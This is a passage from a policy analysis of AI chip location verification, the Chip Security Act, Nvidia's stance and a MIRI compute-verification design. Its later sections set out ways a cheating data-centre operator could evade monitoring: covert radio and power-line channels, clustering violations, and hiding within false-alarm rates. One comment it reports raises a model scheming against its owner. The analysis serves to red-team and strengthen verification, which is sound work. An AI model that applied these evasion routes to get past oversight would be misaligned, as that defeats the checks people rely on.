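- Some internet providers route domestic traffic through other countries, which makes a nearby chip look distant.
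- Data centres with private backbone networks can distort the delays, so they make poor sites for landmarks.

People who measure the internet for a living would probably raise such points, and Juels, Abdou, Kohls and Weinberg co-wrote works in the memo's reference list. But the details could have come from published research rather than the interviews, and none of the seven is an author of the recommended method. The memo documents that the interviews contributed something, but the individual changes are only consistent with their influence and don't prove it.

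The interviews also seem to have covered only half the problem. Brass and Aarne had left the details of the cryptography to future research. All ten of the memo's references are about locating machines or files over the internet, and none covers extracting keys from chips. On physical tampering, the memo mainly offers the hope that future chips will have better hardware protection. A specialist such as Immler, who co-wrote the O'Gara report, could have explained how strong the existing protection was.

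### Later estimates from IAPS

The estimated cost rose as the landmark network grew. Brass and Aarne estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Three dozen servers would therefore cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, consistent with their estimate of less than $1 million. Transformer later reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Over three years, that is at least nine times the earlier total.

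Both totals are small compared with the value of the chips. The older figure stayed in use, but Transformer gives it as the possible cost of the firmware update alone, whereas Brass and Aarne meant the cost of setting up and maintaining the whole software solution. A dated note on the IAPS page for the 2024 paper, with the new number of servers, would have helped prevent the confusion.

By 2026, IAPS was recommending the method more narrowly. Avellar lists it as one of three ways to check a chip's location, alongside physical and video inspections, and suggests using it to decide when to inspect. She also points out that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because smugglers often move chips through a shell company that soon disappears. Chips can't respond to a ping while they are packed in crates, and once the company is gone, nobody is left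 to open its firewall. Investigators then have only the missing reply as evidence, which is useful only if nearly all honest owners reply.

Avellar's text describes the method's limits more precisely than the 2024 summary does. Two years of outside criticism could explain the difference, but a guide to several mechanisms is also more likely to compare their weaknesses than a paper that introduces a single mechanism.

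### Tests with real chips

According to Transformer, the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's servers. It showed that an existing chip can take part in the exchange and that landmarks may not need new hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also cites "working prototypes" on H100s. Neither source gives the number of chips, the size of the errors or the result of any attempt to cheat.

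Google's servers were convenient but may not suit a working system, because Google carries much of its cloud traffic on a private backbone, the kind of network the interview memo advises against. A useful follow-up would compare rented cloud servers with landmarks connected directly to local internet providers, using chips whose positions the testers already know.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel address the weakness that the interviews left out, which is that an adversary with physical access could extract a chip's key. They propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy.

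The result is promising, but "up to" refers to the best result, and a small test can produce a perfect score even when the error rate is fairly high. After 100 identifications without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, about 3,000 would be misidentified at that rate.

Recognising a genuine chip is also easier than rejecting a forgery. An attacker could try to record a chip's fingerprint and reproduce it on another machine, and a high recognition rate does not show whether this would work. The fingerprint must be securely linked to the timed reply. If a chip took a second to produce its fingerprint, the owner could answer the timed challenge from one place and send the fingerprint from another.

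Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, was more optimistic about keys. He told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip and is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would require highly specialised tools, although the article concedes that this might not deter a motivated attacker. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one, which is the property Rohlf asked for. A published attempt to extract the key from an H100, including the time and cost, would be better evidence than either view.

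### Claims about the Chip Security Act

Supporters of the Chip Security Act presented the technology as ready from the start. Before introducing the House bill, Representative Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed, according to Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. Two sources also told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. This is good evidence that location tracking works but, like CNAS's Google example, not that it is secure.

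Opponents were no more careful. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued, without offering measurements, that real-time tracking was "not feasible at scale" and that owners could easily send pings through proxy networks. The proxy objection works against systems that trust an internet address, but not against those that require a timed, signed reply, because a detour through a proxy adds delay.

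He was more persuasive about what a location can prove. A chip in Singapore may be serving a local company or training a model for a Chinese customer who uses it remotely. Supporters can't resolve this with better timing measurements, and the memo acknowledges that remote use is outside its system's scope.

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, as Transformer reported. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied in a fact sheet that the industry was asking for validation at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. This complaint is fair, and it also applies to the association's March 2026 objection that the requirements were unproven, because the association did not specify an error rate or test that would count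 as proof. But Congress could also have funded a pilot with a few thousand chips and a team paid to deceive the location checks, which the fact sheet does not suggest.

The fact sheet claims that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). This is more specific than "proven technology", but more optimistic than the research cited in the interview memo, which supports a median error under 100 kilometres where landmarks are plentiful. In Brass and Aarne's example, the limit was 933 kilometres.

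The same fact sheet claims that Nvidia "admits feasibility". According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged that it could develop a system to transmit "limited telemetry—including information on location and system configuration". The campaigners presented this as an admission that location verification is feasible, though Nvidia's statement was about whether a system could transmit location data, not whether it could do so securely.

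One objection did lead to a more precise claim. The trade groups pointed out that many data centres have no connection to outside networks, so their chips can't answer pings. The Action Fund replied that the bill would also accept site audits, inventories, or certification by a US company that controls the chips. This reply limits the ping method to connected chips and gives alternatives for the rest.

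The argument about timing was less productive. The original bill allowed 180 days, but critics said major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. IAPS estimated that a systematic rollout of tracking could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. Both estimates can be right, because the critics meant new hardware and IAPS meant functions that existing chips already support. Even a six-month rollout would have left almost no room for delay under the original deadline.

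### What Nvidia said and built

Nvidia told congressional staffers in 2025 that it could not meet the bill's requirement to locate its chips, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor. The company said this would take entirely new technology, which would still be easy to fool. Their account, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), contradicts Foster's report that Nvidia's representatives had agreed in technical talks that they could comply.

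Nvidia may have been answering different questions in these conversations. A lobbyist could honestly say no if asked whether chips can be tracked in a way that nobody can deceive, and an engineer could honestly say yes if asked whether a chip's country can be estimated. But both accounts come from Nvidia's opponents in this argument, and Foster acknowledges that Nvidia never put its answer in writing. Others could have checked a written answer that specified what kind of attacker and what level of accuracy Nvidia had in mind.

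Nvidia publicly opposed mandatory tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives about possible tracking functions, the company called proposals for hardware-level tracking or disabling features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". That December, it presented its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that the software's location feature would arrive first on Blackwell chips. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

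At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use the software, the clearest change in any party's position. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the requirement applies to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and that the US government will be able to use the location data in audits. The requirement greatly weakens Nvidia's argument that the function is impossible. It does not resolve the company's other argument, that owners could fool the system, and the customers it covers now include the kind of company that a smuggler might set up.

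Technical review probably did not cause this change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter export controls. In December, Representative John Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had softened his opposition to laws against chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

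### CSET's comparison and the wording of the bill

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared location verification with the alternatives and concluded that the two best methods were ping-based checks and physical inspections. In an accompanying cost-benefit analysis, CSET found pings more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections. Infobae dates the cost finding to September 2026.

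This is a more useful way to assess readiness than asking whether the technology works. The Commerce Department has a limited budget, and even an imperfect check can help it decide where to send inspectors. The inspections also partly test the pings, because an inspector who finds an empty rack where the system reported a chip has discovered a successful deception. CSET's recommendation is very similar to Avellar's, but more explicit in giving pings the main role.

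The bill also changed between its May 2025 version and the one the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The deadline for the first security mechanisms moved from 180 days to one year, and the deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms moved from one year to two. The Commerce Secretary "may" now require the stronger mechanisms, where the earlier version used "shall". They might therefore become compulsory only about four years after the bill becomes law.

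Rehman, who has no legal training and considers the new deadlines far too long, assumes that industry pressure caused the delay. The March 2026 objection can't have prompted the one-year deadline, because the deadline was already in the amendment text filed with the House Rules Committee in 2025, but the trade groups' earlier lobbying could have. Whatever the cause, the longer deadline fits the evidence better, since nobody had published a test of the system against owners who wanted to deceive it.

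In early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. She says the measure would require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad.

Under the March version, the Commerce Department would choose among pings, audits and other methods, and the chosen method would have to allow "reliable verification" as far as practicable. The text does not specify an error rate or an attacker. It would require a report to the department whenever a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. If the rule covered 100,000 chips and the mechanism failed to confirm the location of 1% of them,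 the department would receive reports on 1,000 chips. At the 50% rate that Brass and Aarne feared for the strictest calculation, it would receive reports on 50,000.

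## A verification design published for others to attack

Naci Cankaya published a verification design in June 2026 largely to hear objections to it, whereas most proposers of chip governance published recommendations and heard the objections later. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how two rival states could check what happens inside each other's AI data centres. It is a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's page for the paper lists its goals as recommending priorities and finding out where researchers in the field agree and disagree.

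The paper's example rules cover much more than keeping chips out of a country. States might agree to run only approved models and to ban uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Measuring the total computation in a training run would show little about whether states follow such rules, so Cankaya wants evidence of every individual piece of AI work.

### Taps, hashes and a sealed room

The prover is the side that runs the data centre, and the verifier is the side that wants evidence. Neither trusts chips that the other made. FlexHEG's enclosure would protect a processor that both sides trusted, but Cankaya recommends that the field give much lower priority to building such processors, because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness. The proposed alternative has six steps:

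1. Network taps copy all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They turn each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes and can't be converted back into the data.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier by optical fibre. A glass splitter gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The prover keeps the original data, with a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
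4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must enter the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside the data centre.
5. At least three sets of computers in that environment, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party, compare the data with the hashes, re-run the AI computation and check it against the rules.
6. If the computers agree, a minimal verdict goes to both sides.

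Each hash commits the prover to the original data, because swapping in more innocent-looking data later would break the match. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the prover fails the challenge. If the re-run produces a different output, or the computers' results differ, an investigation follows, but the paper does not define how it would work.

Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The design therefore depends on physical security instead of trusted execution environments. Cameras, sensors or guards would monitor the equipment continuously, and inspectors would check random samples.

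The title calls the design "near-term", and Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. These figures are requirements, though a reader could easily mistake them for estimates. The sections on components describe several parts that don't exist yet. Nobody has built a fixed-circuitry version of the device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and a treaty would probably need that version. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic in the required way. How to install the taps securely and how to power them are also open questions. Cankaya is candid about these gaps, but the abstract on MIRI's page describes the system as meeting the criterion of quick retrofitting and mentions none of the missing parts.

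### Six sets of questions

Cankaya invokes Cunningham's law, the internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. The paper makes firm assertions so that people with experience in international policy, cybersecurity or engineering can correct them. Six numbered boxes put questions to these readers:

- whether evidence of every computation is too ambitious a goal
- how much cheating would matter, and how to distinguish it from a malfunction
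- whether the practical requirements are right
- how simple the taps should be
- whether the traffic entering a group of servers can explain all the traffic leaving it
- where the verifier's own equipment should be

The second box describes the paper's threat model as "under-developed". Cankaya also makes the assumptions about physical security easy to dispute by sorting them into what guards and sensors must watch continuously, what inspectors must sample, and what nobody should trust even after inspection. The design is meant to be red-teamed "on the drawing board" before it is ready for red-teaming in a laboratory.

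O'Gara and colleagues also published questions, but they mostly assume that the mechanisms are worth developing and ask what research would complete them. Cankaya asks in several questions whether the proposal has the wrong aim or rests on a false premise. Such questions show critics where the weak points are, and an author who has asked for corrections can accept one without embarrassment.

The approach still takes a lot of expert time. The paper has long lists of open research questions besides the six boxes, and few hardware engineers will read all of it without pay. Cankaya helps by ending with three priorities for critics: the threat model, the goals of verification, and whether devices that only one side trusts can be combined into a system both sides can rely on.

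### When cheating stops being worthwhile

The security claim assumes a covert adversary, who wants to stay hidden, and rests on a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. In this model, a covert adversary will not cheat when *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the penalty for being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. The penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but more than ten times as large if the chance is 10%.

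The defender's job is easier because the attacker has to stay hidden. A single mistake exposes the attacker, who then can't keep trying as someone who doesn't mind discovery could. The prover also has to keep old data so the verifier can re-examine it years later with better software, and a cheater has to guess what that software will detect.

However, engineers can raise only *p*. *C* depends on how other states would respond to a violation. If a government believed that one secret training run would give it a permanent lead over its rivals, *G* could exceed any penalty, and even certain detection would not deter it. The model is plausible for a state that values the agreement and might cheat in small ways, but much less plausible for one ready to abandon it.

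The verifier detects violations by auditing a random sample of records. Suppose a prover commits 300 violations and the verifier audits 1% of the records. Each violation has a 99% chance of being missed, so the chance that all 300 are missed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The verifier therefore catches at least one about 95% of the time.

An appendix to Cankaya's paper reverses this example. If 1% of all records are violations, 300 random checks will catch at least one 95% of the time. The arithmetic is the same, but any verifier could manage 300 checks, whereas 1% of a large data centre's records is an enormous number to check. The table applies the formula to the appendix's reference fleet of 200,000 chips, which handles about 17 billion requests a day.

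| Method of checking | Checks per day | Chance of catching any of 300 violations that day | Violations per day for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run 1% of requests | 170 million | 95% | 300 |
| Re-run what one 72-chip rack per party can handle | 6.1 million | 10% | 8,300 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs on 100 chips | 11,000 | 0.02% | 4.7 million |

The setup in the top row would need at least 2,000 chips for each of the three parties, or 3% of the fleet, which is within Cankaya's upper cost limit but above the ideal. The middle row follows from Cankaya's suggestion that the sealed environment could be as small as three server racks, and assumes that each rack holds 72 chips and re-runs requests at their original speed. The bottom row covers the paper's backup plan, in which the prover uses cryptography to prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Each proof takes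 one chip about 803 seconds for a fairly small language model.

Sampling is thus good at detecting large-scale cheating and poor at detecting a few serious violations. A secret training run could leave millions of suspicious records. But if in one day a prover made 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, the three racks would probably miss them all. Repeating this every day for a month would raise the chance of detection to 96%. These figures support Cankaya's claim that the forbidden use of an approved model is the hardest violation to detect.

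### The assumption to attack first

The 95% figure assumes that the samples are independent, that each check detects any violation in its sample, and that every violation leaves a record. If the checks detected only half of the violations, the figure would fall to 78%. If all 300 violations lay within one long stretch of hashes, and the verifier could only sample whole stretches, it would fall to 1%. Such clustering is a realistic concern because, in the simplest version of the design, a hash does not correspond to a complete file, and the verifier has to request stretches long enough to contain one. Better screening software would fix the detection problem, and finer records would help with the clustering.

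Reviewers should start with the assumption that every violation leaves a record, because no amount of sampling can compensate if it is false. The verifier's chance of finding unrecorded work is zero whether the audit covers 1% of the records or all of them. The assumption could fail in three ways:

- the prover has a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about
- information leaves a monitored building by some route other than the tapped cables
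- someone has tampered with the taps

Leaks from a monitored building are the easiest of these to test. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals and affects the power lines that supply it, and a cheater could use these effects to send a message. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

A leak of one kilobit per second comes to about 11 megabytes a day. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak out at that rate, so the channel would be useless for stealing the product of a secret training run. But 11 megabytes is nearly two million words of plain text, more than enough for the answers a model gives when somebody uses it for a forbidden purpose. The same leak rate could be acceptable for a ban on secret training and unacceptable for a ban on particular uses, so one figure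 for "covert bandwidth" can't support both claims.

Cankaya proposes a suitable test in which a red team tries to run undeclared work on monitored hardware at a significant scale and get the results out. Nobody could dispute a success, but a failure would be harder to interpret until somebody defined "significant". The second box of questions includes a request for experts to help define it.

### From the Oxford paper to version 0.2

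Eight weeks before the MIRI paper, Oxford AI governance researchers Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) published a design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash the content of the traffic and remove ways for a prover to hide a message, such as in unused packet header fields or the timing between packets.

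The device fills some header fields with random numbers, because outsiders could hijack the connection if those fields were predictable. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send coded messages. Both sides therefore contribute a number, and each must commit to its own before either reveals one, so neither controls the result.

In the Oxford paper, Cankaya and colleagues divide verification into four levels and claim to address only the second, capturing evidence and transmitting it safely. They leave out finding hidden data centres, physically guarding the site, re-running computations and judging whether those computations broke a rule. They say the device would not directly prevent secret work, but would make it infeasible to send the results out through the tapped cables. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers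 for a few months, plus comparatively cheap materials. That estimate is reasonable for a device that performs the function, but it doesn't cover a version that a hostile state has tried to defeat.

In June, Cankaya was more cautious about the device, writing that the arrangement of mutually distrustful processors "needs engineering validation and red-teaming" and asking how an alarm could reach the verifier securely if the processors disagreed. The paper was also more ambitious about the system, covering all four levels, including whether somebody used a model for a forbidden purpose. Review may have prompted the extra caution, but in a paper on a whole system there is also more reason to discuss how a component might fail, so these changes don't establish that review had an effect.

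Cankaya thanks Aaron Scher, Mauricio Baker and Jonathan Ng for feedback on version 0.1 of the June paper, but doesn't list what changed or credit any of them with a specific change, so readers can't tell what the first round of review achieved. Ng had co-written the Oxford paper, and Scher and Baker had each led one of the three works that it describes as major overviews of the field. Like CNAS's reviewers, they knew the subject well and probably shared many of the author's assumptions. The public questions were a way to reach other people.

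### What the comments changed

Cankaya posted the version meant for comments under the same title on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. The post is labeled "Version 0.2", while the copy on MIRI's site has no version number. The two texts are nearly identical, though the post has an extra footnote explaining that audits may come late but the consequences of cheating must come in time to deter it. Neither copy attributes any wording to a commenter.

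| Objection | Reply in the thread |
|---|---|
| A state could build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about | Very important, but outside the paper's scope and more political than technical |
| Exact re-running needs every piece of software to behave identically each time | Already normal when models answer requests |
| Training across several data centres needs secure links between them | Unusual enough not to be an immediate obstacle; random sampling of the links could help |
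| Screening software would raise too many false alarms | None |
| A model could scheme against its owner while the owner obeys the rules | None |
| The prover seems to control too much of the sampling | None |
| Cheap, coarse monitoring should come first | None |

The exchange about re-running shows how useful this kind of review can be. A commenter argued that one unpredictable component anywhere would break an exact replay, and that the burden of preventing this would drive serious work to unmonitored computers. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and cited experiments. In the only documented change of mind in the LessWrong thread, the commenter conceded the point for running models but not for training them.

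In another reply, to the commenter who asked about training across several sites, Cankaya conceded that it probably makes sense to start by verifying how finished models run, and to rely on later audits of the models themselves until methods for verifying training are ready. That statement would help readers more in the paper's abstract than in a comment. A government that wanted an agreement to slow down AI development would care most about training, which is less ready to be verified.

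The most damaging objection came from a commenter called Fowler, who doubted that catching a single violation would be enough. AI "inspector agents" would do much of the screening by reading the sampled records and judging what somebody was using a model for. Fowler expected them to flag so much innocent work that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore the flags. A second commenter added that a cheater could get away with violations even if they were sampled, by staying within the normal rate of false alarms.

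Rough numbers support them. If the three racks check 6.1 million requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in a million, the verifier will get about six false alarms a day. A prover who commits 8,300 violations a day will add about three true alarms, so an alarm is twice as likely to be false as true. If the software wrongly flags one request in 10,000, the three true alarms will be mixed in with about 600 false ones. So *p* in the deterrence formula should be the chance that the verifier can prove a violation, which may be far below the chance of sampling one.

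Cankaya's paper had already raised part of this problem, noting that a mismatch could come from a cosmic ray as well as from cheating. It calls for tests to find the typical false alarms and for an agreed procedure that reliably establishes the cause of each one, but it treats the investigation as partly political and out of scope. The second commenter argues convincingly that the false alarm rate is a property of the detector, so engineers have to measure it before diplomats can agree on how to respond to an alarm.

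One response would be to split the claim. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is, in Cankaya's words, "unambiguous and deterministic", so its false alarms should be rare and easy to explain. Judging what somebody used the model for has neither property, so a third version of the paper could claim the first ability for the near term and treat the second as research. A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, avoids some of the difficulty by measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The part it can't predict gives the verifier an upper limit on how much hidden information could have left, rather than an accusation.

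The other unanswered objections are less serious. The worry about control of the sampling is only partly justified, since under the paper's design, the verifier already chooses the samples and does not rely on the prover's labels for the records. The question about a scheming model is a good one, because a re-run would reproduce a harmful output, and a penalty for the owner might not deter the model. But a treaty between states may not be the right tool for that problem, and Cankaya could say in one sentence whether the design is meant to address it.

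The commenter who wanted coarse monitoring was the only one to answer a numbered question directly. They proposed using data that cloud providers already collect to sort work into training, running models and "potentially training", and inspecting anything in the last category. Such a system would prove much less than Cankaya's but could start sooner, and false alarms would matter less because a flag would lead only to an inspection. The commenter also disclosed having applied to work on a related project with Fowler.

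For version 0.2 and the comments on it, the grade is "no change found". A text that Cankaya reviewed for someone else gives a clearer result. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified introduction to the subject on LessWrong, thanks Cankaya for reading a draft and reports a request to emphasise that the scheme is a proposal and that many pieces need extensive work. That one sentence documents a change, and Cankaya could have recorded what Scher, Baker and Ng contributed in the same way.

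### Paying for red-teaming

Volunteers can criticise a design on paper, but attacking hardware takes equipment and months of skilled work. Longview Philanthropy offered to fund some of this work in a call for applications that cited the CNAS and RAND reports of January 2024. Longview set aside $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, and adversarial testing was one of the five kinds of work it sought.

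Longview wanted tests of security features in existing chips, such as secure memory and secure boot. It was especially interested in flaws that software updates cannot fix, since these would force proposers to wait for another generation of chips. It also wanted tests of new mechanisms, including location checks, enclosures and devices that limit how fast data can leave a server. It suggested contests between teams of builders and breakers to test the data-limiting devices.

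The call also describes one prototype more precisely than the campaign material for the Chip Security Act does. According to Longview, an early system for checking a chip's location trusted the server's ordinary processor, and somebody still had to assess whether an attacker could extract its keys or mislead it with delayed replies.

Longview's reasoning about attackers is close to Cankaya's. It called the covert setting the "sweet spot" among the three adversarial settings in the CNAS report. It thought that verifying ordinary companies takes no special hardware, and that probably nothing can stop a state that tampers openly. A red team hired to test a device for the covert setting should therefore have to avoid detection as well as defeat the device. A break-in that leaves obvious traces would show that a mechanism isn't tamper-proof, but the mechanism could still be tamper-evident.

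Two features of the call could weaken the testing. People who test new mechanisms must work closely with the developers, which gives them access to designs but may make them reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. The call also mentions a possible seed grant of $2 million to $10 million for an organisation to build FlexHEG. The budget for the whole round is in the same range, so this one grant could leave little money for testing.

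A call for proposals is evidence that a funder offered money, but it doesn't show who received it, what they tested or whether a proposer revised a claim afterwards. To show that, the funder would need to report, for each grant, which system was tested, the testers' budget and level of access, the class of weakness they found and how the developer responded, all of which it could do without publishing a working method of attack.

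The budget matters because a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a small team defeats a device for $200,000, a state can certainly do so. But a state with a hundred times the money may still succeed where the team failed, and Cankaya points out that it could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment. Longview hoped that testing would either find flaws or credibly demonstrate resilience, even to people without technical training. Finding flaws is a realistic aim for a grant of this size. Anyone who claims resilience should report how much the testers spent.

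Parts of Cankaya's design were ready for laboratory attack in June 2026, though the full design was not. The paper says electrical engineers could easily use ordinary electronics to demonstrate jamming, which would drown out signals leaking from a server. A funder could pay one team to build the jammer and another to get a message past it, then publish the highest rate the second team achieved. That would replace the estimate of kilobits per second with a measurement and test the assumption that all the sampling depends on.

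## Public corrections and a claim cited by China's internet regulator

Cankaya asked for objections to a draft before anyone relied on it. A public correction addresses a claim that other people are already repeating, sometimes in a badly distorted form. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government questioned Nvidia about back doors in its chips and attributed such a claim to unnamed American experts.

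### What the regulator said

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator wrote that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips. It added that experts in the US AI field had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were "already mature". CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), an English report from Chinese state media, says in almost the same words that the technologies "have matured".

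Some English-language press reported a stronger claim. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator says that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". In this version the chips already contain the technology, whereas a company could have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product.

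The regulator added to the confusion. It asked Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20 chips already on sale in China, which suggests it suspected an existing feature. But it also cited lawmakers who had called for tracking features, which they would have had little reason to do if the chips already had them.

The summons was not a penalty, and according to Geopolitechs the likely fines for a company were at most 500,000 yuan. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The US memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop doing business with it. Nvidia had a lot to lose, since $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue came from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to a Reuters story reproduced on Representative Foster's official website.

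### Where the claim may have come from

The regulator did not name its experts, and its source is unknown. CGTN followed the claim with Representative Foster's statement that much of the technology to track chips was already in Nvidia's products, but did not call him the source. Foster had made that statement to Reuters on 5 May 2025. The Reuters story also cites unnamed independent technical experts and quotes Tim Fist, who co-wrote both CNAS reports, so it fits the description "US AI experts" fairly well.

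It does not fit the claim about remote shutdown. Foster also wanted a rule to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters described this as more complex than location verification, and Foster wanted to ask manufacturers how they would "actually implement this". Reuters added that even location checks were not yet widely used.

Two official texts could also have played a part. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to include location technology in chips before export. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". The word "existing" could easily have alarmed China's regulator, since Chinese companies were buying the chips.

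The table compares these texts with the two CNAS reports, which are the kind of expert work the regulator may have had in mind.

| Text | Location | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | A proposed way to track who owns each chip | A proposed module that would block a chip without a valid licence |
| CNAS, December 2024 | Core function "could already be available" through an Nvidia interface for the H100 | Proposed licences that run out; no support for shutdown at will |
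| Foster's interview, May 2025 | Much of the technology already in Nvidia's chips | A proposed rule, harder to implement |
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | A proposed requirement | No requirement for a kill switch, according to the bill's campaigners |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "New and existing" features to explore | No mention in the passage on chip location |

None of these texts describes remote shutdown as an existing feature of an Nvidia data-centre chip, but a hurried reader of the December paper could have thought it was. CNAS listed Nvidia among the firms whose chips had "many of the features needed" for restriction and verification, and two sentences later wrote that some firms offered licences allowing "remote deactivation of certain chip features". The text did not name those firms, and switching off one feature is different from switching off a chip.

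The January report contains a better reason for Chinese concern. CNAS suggested that firmware updates could put early licences on exported chips. It also wrote that the security features, once governments had made them mandatory, "need not be used immediately". Even an official who didn't believe that the H20 had a back door could reasonably worry about a dormant function in future chips, or about a later update to chips already in China.

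A remote kill command needs a route into the machine, so an owner can block it by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks. A licence has the opposite default, because the chip stops unless it receives a renewal, and disconnecting it cuts off the renewals. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, thought that such "stay alive" signals could partly work but would be very obvious.

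Owners of H20s could have tested their chips for an active licence. Petrie and colleagues had suggested renewing FlexHEG licences every three months, so a chip that ran for four months with no outside connection could not have had an active three-month licence. The test would not rule out a dormant function that new firmware could switch on.

The Chinese government also had reasons for suspicion that did not depend on American research. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had warned about back doors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. The regulator may have taken its claim from an expert text, a news story about one, or another source.

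### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia replied the same evening in an email to the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, denying that its chips had back doors or gave anyone a means of "remote access or control". *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) reported the denial on 1 August. The *People's Daily* then published an opinion piece urging Nvidia to prove that its products were safe (Jiang, 2025, *‘How can we trust you?’*).

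Nvidia published a longer answer in English and Chinese on 5 August, as Reuters' *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* (2025) reported. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide encryption with a government backdoor. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip.

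The post clearly denies remote shutdown but is less clear about location. Signing a reply to a timed challenge doesn't give anyone control over a chip, so Nvidia could truthfully deny having back doors while selling chips with the attestation functions that a location check needs. "No spyware" rules out secret tracking, but not the optional location software that Nvidia presented that December. The post also doesn't address the regulator's literal claim that the technologies were mature.

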